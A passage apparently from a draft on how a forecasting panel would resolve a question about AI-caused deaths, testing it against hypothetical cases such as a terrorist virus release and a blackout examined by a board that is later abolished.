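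Suppose terrorists release a virus in 2029 that kills 3,000 people. One country's inquiry finds that an AI system supplied a step the group could not have worked out alone. Another country's inquiry finds that the group included a trained virologist who did not need the help. The panel has to decide whether fewer than 1,000 people would probably have died without the system, and it could easily split three to two. Many forecasters might think the result wrong, but they would know who decided, by what standard, and when the decision became final.

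**An abolished body.** Suppose Congress creates an investigations board in 2028. The next year the board begins to examine a blackout that killed 1,200 people during a heat wave, but the government closes it before it reports. If another agency takes over the case, that agency's report counts. If none does, the panel decides in 2033 from what is publicly known by then.

The draft works least well if the board has been abolished. The question would still resolve, but if the board had published nothing and the developer had kept its records private, the panel might vote No even though an AI system had caused the blackout. The author could tell the panel to count a developer's refusal to release its records as evidence against it. But this would be weak evidence that the developer's system had caused the deaths, because a developer might also refuse because of a lawsuit or to protect trade secrets.
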